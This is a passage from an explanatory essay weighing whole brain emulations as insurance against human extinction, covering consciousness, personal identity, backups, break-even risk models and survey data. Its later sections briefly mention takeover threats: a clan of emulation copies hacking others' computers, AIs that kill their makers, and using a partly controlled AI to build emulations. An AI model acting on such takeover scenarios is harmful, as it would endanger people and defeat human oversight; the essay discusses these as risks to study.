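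If emulations count as humanity because they have the right kind of mental life, an AI that engineers built from scratch might count too. Sauchelli accepts that, on some theories of the mind, humanity might not be extinct in a world containing only such AIs. Emulations seem to have a stronger claim, since they would remember human lives. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would exclude both by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", because it may matter to us that the survivors have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that such a feeling of kinship should guide policy only if there is a good reason for it.

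### Would anyone be conscious?

If dogs and chimpanzees have experiences, as most people believe, a pandemic that killed only humans would leave plenty of conscious life on Earth. Emulations, unlike these animals, might preserve conscious life with human thoughts, plans and culture.

Functionalists believe emulations would be conscious, because they think a mind depends on how its parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defends a version of this view with a thought experiment. Suppose the view is false, and a silicon duplicate of someone's brain would produce the same behaviour but no experience. Engineers could turn the brain into the duplicate gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, because each chip would respond to its neighbours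 just as the neuron did, but the person's consciousness would have to disappear somewhere along the way.

Consciousness might vanish all at once, so that swapping a single neuron could end a rich stream of experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature works so abruptly. Or consciousness might fade. Halfway through the replacement, a man watching a basketball game would see the players' bright red shirts as a tepid pink while sincerely insisting that they were bright red. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he was experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely too, and concludes that the duplicate would probably be conscious, though he admits that the argument is not a proof.

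In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that something has clearly gone wrong with this man, since his ability to observe his own experience has failed completely. Mogensen's own reply is for people who think consciousness requires living neurons, much as water requires hydrogen and oxygen. They could say that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is happening in a brain. Halfway through, there would be no definite answer to whether the man was still having his original vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a different one. The shirts would therefore never look pink to him, and replacing any single neuron would not end his original experience.

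This reply requires accepting that there may be no fact about whether someone is conscious. It weakens what Mogensen calls perhaps the strongest argument that silicon can support consciousness, but it doesn't show that silicon can't.

Chomanski describes the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's more specific biological proposal that consciousness may come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation would have to reproduce the brain in much finer detail than most plans assume, and might still lack the hardware that consciousness requires.

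The chips in Chalmers's argument also differ from the computers that would probably run emulations. Each chip replaces one neuron, so the physical connections stay the same. In an emulation, each processor would simulate millions of neurons in turn, and the connections between them would be stored as numbers in memory. Functionalists can reply that those numbers still affect one another in the right pattern, but someone could accept Chalmers's argument about chips and still reject that reply.

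If the sceptics are right, the million emulations might go on designing machines, writing novels and holding elections without experiencing any of it. Intelligent life would have survived, but it is hard to see what would be good about its future. Bostrom has warned of a society with advanced technology and great wealth but no one conscious to benefit from them. He expects sufficiently faithful emulations to be conscious, but worries that competition could gradually replace complete minds with more efficient programs that have no experiences. A Scientific American article argues that uploads themselves might not be conscious, and that this is a reason not to upload our brains.

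In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) responds to the uncertainty with a rule for how to treat virtual laboratory animals. As BioEdge quotes it, we should assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. A researcher who would give a real mouse a painkiller should therefore give the emulated mouse a virtual one.

Sandberg's rule is a cautious assumption when deciding whether to hurt or delete an emulation, because the worst that can happen is some wasted kindness. Relying on it to decide whether emulations could replace humanity is reckless, since a mistake could end all humanlike experience. One can consistently follow the rule in the laboratory and still refuse to count emulations as a full substitute for living people.

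### Would they be the same people?

More than 8 billion people die in the pandemic. Even if every emulation came from a different person and continued that person's life, only about one person in 8,000 would have survived. Whether an emulation does continue the original person's life depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

Parfit imagined a machine that scans a person, destroys her and builds a replica in each of two other places. She can't be identical to both replicas, because they are two people, and nothing favours one over the other, so Parfit agreed that she is neither. But he argued against counting this as death, because "two does not equal zero" (quoted in *Replication Ethics*, Kent 2019). He thought the outcome was about as good for her as ordinary survival, because her psychological continuity with each replica is what matters.

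The philosopher Susan Schneider argues instead that uploading only makes a copy of a person. People normally follow a continuous path through space, whereas a scan sends information to a computer and leaves the brain behind. On this view, everyone who lived before the pandemic is dead, and the emulations are new people with the memories of those who died.

Michael Cerullo, of the Brain Preservation Foundation, defends "branching identity", the view that one person can continue in several successors at once. On this view, as McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending it would be a death. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a branch may be acceptable if the memories persist. Suppose the million emulations came from a thousand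 people, and a fault erased all but one copy of each person. On Cerullo's view, 999,000 people would have died, whereas on the other view, a thousand people would have lost some recent memories.

Future science might change this debate, as Kent illustrates with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genetics, people in some societies could reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people care about. A theory of consciousness might similarly reveal something about identity that nobody can yet imagine, although people could still disagree about whether it mattered.

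Biostasis is the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, so those who work in it have a practical interest in the answer. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire, and 22 did so between April and June 2025. On average, they gave emulation a 62 per cent chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. They also said whether they thought the best possible emulation would be genuine revival, with continuity of experience:

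| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards thinking that it would | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards thinking that it would not | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

73 per cent at least leaned towards calling it revival, but the sample is small, and people who have chosen this work are probably more hopeful than most. Respondents with no interest in biostasis for themselves could also answer on behalf of someone they knew who had signed up.

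Other groups are more divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists in which about half felt that an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a survey of philosophers, published in 2023, in which 40.1 per cent thought that a teletransporter would kill its user and 35.2 per cent thought the user would survive. In the 2009 survey that Shulman used, slightly more respondents chose survival than death.

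The emulations' own opinion would not settle whether humanity had survived. One of the biostasis practitioners pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would still be enthusiastic afterwards. The million emulations might therefore all agree that they had survived the pandemic, because people who doubted that uploading was survival had refused to be scanned.

Identity may matter more than anything else to a person deciding whether to be scanned, but it matters less to existential risk. Kent notes that many people think human extinction would be much worse than the death of 99 per cent of us, because it would also prevent all future lives. If the emulations are conscious and can flourish, those future lives remain possible even if Schneider is right. Having the right memories hardly helps if the emulations are not conscious.

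A psychological theory of what we are also adds to the list of possible catastrophes. Sauchelli points out that if our survival requires continuous memory, an event that broke everyone's chain of memories could threaten our existence. On that view, malware that wiped the memories of all million emulations would kill them, even if they all kept running.

### What an old copy leaves out

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who pays for a backup every year. After she dies in a parachuting accident, a new Shriya wakes in August, remembers nothing since March, and has to retake her knitting course. She would have lost far more if the backup were ten years old, and if it dated from when she was five, she would probably grow into a very different person. Schwitzgebel suggests that death would become a matter of degree. In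 Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg similarly calls such losses "partial deaths".

Shriya's friend Alaleh can tell her what she missed, but if a whole population restarted from old saves, nobody could tell the others what they had missed. People whose saves predated the disaster might not know what had destroyed their society, and might make the same mistake again.

They would also have to decide which obligations still held. Schwitzgebel asks whether the new Shriya must give lectures that the old one promised in July. He thinks perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, but perhaps not if it is five years old. A state would face the same difficulty, with more at stake, if its leaders were restarted from backups older than its latest arms treaty.

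A stored copy that nobody will ever restart is harder to classify. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg raised the possibility of storing an emulation indefinitely instead of shutting it down for good. This may make no difference to the person stored. Schwitzgebel argues that someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it, because he has put her at risk. On this reasoning, a backup is valuable to her because it gives her a chance to live again. If there is no such chance, keeping the backup does no more for her than destroying it.

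If all million emulations were on tape, with a 10 per cent chance that anyone would ever restart them, they would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. It would be misleading to say that a million people had survived.

### A million copies or a million people

If most emulations are copies of a few people, as Hanson forecasts, a large population could preserve very little of human knowledge and culture. A million copies of one engineer would remember the same childhood, have the same professional training and speak the same few languages.

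A language spoken by one person in 10,000 would have about 800,000 speakers today. A million people chosen at random would include about 100 speakers. A thousand people would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one, however many copies each of them made. Copies could learn the language later if recordings and textbooks survived, and over decades they would take up different work and become less alike. But they could not recover skills and customs that nobody had written down.

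Kent asks whether variety also has value for its own sake. Suppose someone can either run one person's life, Alice's, many times or run the same number of different people's lives once each. Alice's lives are all identical, and no emulated life affects the outside world. Variety therefore has no practical use, so any preference for it must be about the value of the lives themselves. One possible view, "replication futility", is that repeating Alice's life adds nothing. Another, "replication inferiority", is that each repetition adds less than a new person would. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

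The emulations that survived the pandemic would differ more than these Alices, since each would have its own work and friends. Kent argues that if repeating a life exactly adds nothing, then repeating it with one patch of colour briefly a shade different adds almost nothing. But nobody knows how different two lives must be before both count in full. A formula for measuring this might also imply that some people alive today matter less because their lives are alike. Ignoring similarity is risky too. Scanning one brain and copying it is cheaper than scanning many, so someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might find the person who was easiest to emulate and run copies of her everywhere.

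One can value variety without such a formula. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, so it objects to deleting the last copy of an emulated brain. By this standard, an attacker who erased 999,999 of a million identical saves would destroy nothing irreplaceable, while one who erased the only saves of 999,999 different people would destroy almost everything. Running copies fall in between, because each has learned things that the others don't know. But a society with a million copies of the engineer would usually preserve more by scanning one fisherman from a remote island than by making another million copies of her.

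## Would creating emulations lower the total risk of extinction?

Even if emulations count fully as survivors, creating them might cause the kind of catastrophe they are supposed to survive. Their value as insurance therefore depends on both the one-time risk of creating them and the yearly risk of extinction afterwards. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls the one-time risk a "step risk" and the yearly risk a "state risk".

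### How long the gain takes to repay the danger

Suppose that without emulations, intelligent life faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, h0. Its chance of surviving t years is then e^(−h0 × t). Creating emulations kills everyone with chance p. If it doesn't, the yearly risk changes to h1, so the chance of surviving both the transition and the next t years is (1 − p) × e^(−h1 × t). If h1 is lower than h0, the two chances are equal when

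t = −ln(1 − p)/(h0 − h1)

If p is 10 per cent, h0 is 0.2 per cent and h1 is 0.05 per cent, creating emulations lowers the total risk of extinction only over periods longer than about 70 years. Twenty years after the transition, the chance of having survived is 89 per cent with emulations and 96 per cent without them. After 1,000 years, it is 55 per cent with emulations and 14 per cent without them. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true value of p, h0 or h1.

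| Risk of the transition (p) | Yearly risk without emulations (h0) | Yearly risk with them (h1) | Years to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 7 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 70 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 460 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0% | 53 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.19% | 1,050 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% or more | Never |

Creating emulations can lower the total risk only if h1 is lower than h0. Protection from natural disasters alone would hardly justify the transition risk. If h0 were 1 in 87,000 a year, the probable upper limit on natural extinction risk, even perfect protection would take about 9,200 years to offset a 10 per cent transition risk. The argument for emulations as insurance therefore depends on human-made risks, which are much harder to estimate.

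The 70 years needed to break even also start only once the protection begins. If the first emulations depended on human technicians and a self-sufficient site took another 50 years to build, the break-even point would come 120 years after the transition.

In this model, each year of delay exposes people to an extra 0.15 per cent risk. A year's delay still lowers the total risk if the preparation done in that time reduces p from 10 per cent to less than about 9.86 per cent. With these numbers, even fairly ineffective preparation would justify a delay.

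h0 may be higher than it looks. We can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step towards becoming such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. AIs that kill their makers and colonise the galaxy can't explain why we see no one, because they would be as visible as their makers would have been. Kenzi Amodei, whose views *Superintelligence 27* summarises, therefore worries more about disasters that might happen before advanced AI.

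A higher h0 would shorten the time to break even. But emulations spreading through space would be visible too, so if the hard step is ahead of us, other civilisations either rarely created emulations or got little lasting protection from them. The hard step may instead be behind us, for example if life almost never begins.

### Replacing people or living beside them

If emulations replace humans, the risk of extinction depends only on how well emulations survive. If the two live side by side, extinction requires either one disaster that kills both or separate disasters that kill each. Emulations can therefore lower the total risk even if they are more fragile than humans, as long as they are vulnerable to different disasters.

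Suppose that each year there is a 0.05 per cent chance of a disaster that kills both humans and emulations, a 0.15 per cent chance of one that kills only humans and a 0.3 per cent chance of one that kills only emulations. The table shows how long intelligent life would last on average.

| Who is alive at the start | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 500 years |
| Emulations only | 290 years |
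| Both, but emulations stop if humans die out | 500 years |
| Both, and neither can bring the other back | 590 years |
| Both, and humans can restart emulations | 710 years |
| Both, and each can quickly bring the other back | 1,980 years |

Most of the benefit comes from each population's ability to restore the other. Without it, once a disaster has destroyed one population, a second disaster could destroy the other at any later time. Humans with suitable computers could restart emulations from stored copies, but emulations would find it much harder to bring back humans from frozen embryos. Under these assumptions, the 0.05 per cent used for h1 in the earlier example is realistic only if each population can restore the other.

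The table also assumes that the two populations don't endanger each other. If their coexistence added a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of a war that killed both, the total risk would return to 0.2 per cent and the benefit would disappear. A war that killed only the humans would not end intelligent life, but it would be the worst disaster in human history and would leave only the emulations, the more fragile population.

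### What could go wrong during the transition

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes a world with emulations as unstable. Emulated researchers could design more powerful AI faster than humans can. A "clan" of copies of one person might take over by outcompeting others economically or hacking their computers. These dangers add to those raised by Shulman, who argues that superorganisms would tolerate heavy losses in war, and by Eckersley and Sandberg, who argue that insecure computers would give an advantage to whoever attacked first.

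An arms race would increase the risk by rewarding whoever skimped on safety. Salamon points out that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a country with that lead could run emulations a thousand times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time before its rival caught up. Salamon sees this as an advantage because the leader could use the time to design careful safety measures. But a rival that expected this would have good reason to attack before the emulations started running.

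The first emulations probably wouldn't be that fast. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an analysis from 2026, estimates that they could run at up to about five times human speed. The model has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the processors must synchronise before the next update. At five times human speed, that leaves 20 microseconds per update, of which the neuron calculations take about 11. At ten times, it leaves only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculations alone. Unless someone found a simpler model of the brain or built very different computers, a four-year lead would amount to at most about 20 years of thinking. A war between fast and slow minds is therefore a danger for a later stage of the technology.

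Ordinary AI systems are more likely than emulations to be the first to displace human workers. Shulman notes that many scientists expect emulations to be able to replace people in almost every part of the economy, and those who live on their wages would then lose both their income and their bargaining power. In the 2026 analysis, however, running one early emulation costs roughly $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work, depending on its speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. If the cost of computing halved every two years, emulations would take 11 to 15 years to match that, and ordinary AI systems would probably be cheaper throughout.

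### Would research on brains speed up other AI?

Some of the danger might come before anyone builds an emulation. Researchers who learn how parts of the brain work could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design without copying any particular person. Bostrom considers this the least safe route to human-level AI. Eth explains that such a system would be messier than one designed from scratch, and so harder to make safe. It also wouldn't inherit a whole person's character, which an emulation might.

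*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent online essay, accepts that a true emulation could be very helpful. Its main objection to the field is that researchers would have to emulate many parts of the brain before they could emulate all of it, and those parts would be powerful long before the project was finished. AI companies could take them and train them into something far from human. A project that stalled most of the way through would have made the world more dangerous without producing an emulation.

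In the discussion of the essay, one critic agrees with it about projects that aim for a complete emulation but defends mapping the brain's wiring. The critic thinks most of the cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm, which smaller studies will probably reveal anyway, while human drives such as compassion depend on thousands of distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain. In this view, wiring maps would help researchers find the important groups and might show how to give an AI good motives. The author replies that funders have a poor record of telling safe research from harmful research, and compares choosing a project to shopping in a used-car lot where there is probably one good deal but no way to recognise it.

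But at a 2019 workshop, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because emulation requires copying low-level processes more than understanding the brain's algorithms (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). The 2026 analysis estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would bring that AI forward by only about a day. The danger of speeding up AI therefore looks small at today's level of funding. This is compatible with the essay's argument, which is about a project that comes close to succeeding and costs far more than $100 million.

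### One dangerous transition or two

People may still want more capable AI after they have emulations. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, warns that humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one, and that the total risk could be higher if emulations came first.

Let p be the risk of the transition to emulations, q the risk of developing advanced AI without them and r the risk of developing it with their help. Emulations lower the total risk only if

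(1 − p) × (1 − r) > 1 − q

If p is 10 per cent and q is 30 per cent, emulations lower the total risk only if they reduce the risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. If p stays the same and q is 5 per cent, they can't lower the total risk even by making AI perfectly safe. If q is 86 per cent, reducing it to 84 per cent is enough. This is why someone who is very pessimistic about AI may want emulations first, while an optimist who agrees about everything else doesn't.

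Opinion among people who worried about AI seems to have shifted early on. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, Salamon reports that the vast majority of people in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. Two years later, Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser led another workshop, whose participants gave humanity only about a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first. Their best guess was nevertheless that nobody should speed up emulation technology, mainly because doing so would probably bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare. The two groups were answering different questions, since someone can prefer emulations to come first and still think that hurrying them would backfire. The second workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it had collected these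 judgements.

There are several reasons to think r would be lower than q. Emulations would already be numerous, and perhaps fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over biological humans, and they could watch it more closely. Salamon suggests that, before the technology is ready, we use what psychologists already know about people to choose whom to emulate and to design institutions for the emulations. 80,000 Hours says researchers will almost certainly emulate worms and other simple animals first, which would give society some warning.

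The best-known argument that emulations would lower the risk is that they may inherit human motives. Nobody is sure what goals a very advanced AI would have, or whether it would have any, whereas a faithful copy of a kind person should at least start out kind. But people can be selfish and cruel, and 80,000 Hours points out that good motives might not last in an environment as strange as an emulation's.

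An emulation might also be good enough to do a job without keeping the values of the person it was copied from. The hardest part to copy is how synapses change over hours and days, because drugs, hormones and sleep all affect the process. According to the 2026 analysis, small mistakes in copying it could alter someone's personality in much the way long-term drug use does, and an upload might turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, told the 2019 workshop that emulations might gain an advantage by giving up part of their humanity. If so, competition would favour the less human ones.

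The sources also disagree about how well people would understand an emulation. 80,000 Hours thinks our experience of human intelligence might make emulations easier to understand than other AI. The 2026 analysis argues that researchers can already see far more of what happens inside language models, and will have spent much more effort designing and testing them. Experience of people is probably a good guide to how an unmodified emulation would behave for a few days, but a poor one once an emulation has edited its own brain.

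### Which is likely to come first

Most forecasts suggest that human-level AI will arrive before emulations, in which case emulations couldn't help with that transition.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human.

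The participants judged brain simulations the most likely type of computer system to be conscious in principle, with a median estimate of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine-learning systems. But few expected them to be first:

| First digital mind | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning system | 50% |
| Brain simulation | 15% |
| Another type, such as a quantum computer | 10% |
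| None will ever exist | 20% |

Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median estimate of 27.5 per cent that any digital mind would exist before human-level AI. The survey had no question specifically about emulations, but a conscious emulation would count as a digital mind, so emulations should be less likely than this to arrive before human-level AI. Participants cited practical obstacles, including the slow progress of brain scanning and the failure of earlier brain simulation projects to meet their goals. The sample probably overrepresented people who consider digital minds likely or important, and medians from such a speculative survey are only a rough guide.

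Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were more confident. Hanson had bet Matthew Barnett that emulations would come before human-level AI built from scratch. Barnett posted the question on the site as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and at one point 71 users together gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning.

The 2026 analysis also predicts that human-level AI will arrive before human emulations, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It cites an optimistic estimate by Schons that the first human emulation might arrive by the late 2040s, with an uncertainty of another 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Even that emulation might be unable to form new memories. Only a very large increase in funding for brain research, or a long international ban on advanced AI, seems likely to reverse the order.

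### If advanced AI comes first

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to build emulations, but otherwise it could help people build them much sooner, though probably not within weeks. According to the 2026 analysis, working out how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature. Testing the method on mice would take another two to four months, and scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take about as long as the mouse tests. The total would be six months if almost everything went right, and more realistically a year or more.

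Salamon suggested a middle course of using a limited, partly controlled AI to create emulations, which would then help to design more powerful AI safely. Everyone would have to stop improving AI for at least a year while waiting for the emulations. The 2026 analysis gives a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for this and, if so, a 10 per cent chance that countries would agree to such a pause. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research now would make emulations available about nine days sooner and reduce existential risk by roughly 3 in a million. Most of the inputs are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for emulation to be a major part of preparing for AI.

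Emulations could still protect against whatever risks remained after the arrival of advanced AI. The transition to emulations might be safer by then, because capable AI systems could supervise it, but there might also be less risk left to reduce. If AI had already helped to reduce h0 from 0.2 to 0.06 per cent, and h1 were still 0.05 per cent, emulations would need about 100 years to offset a transition risk of 1 per cent and more than 1,000 years to offset one of 10 per cent.
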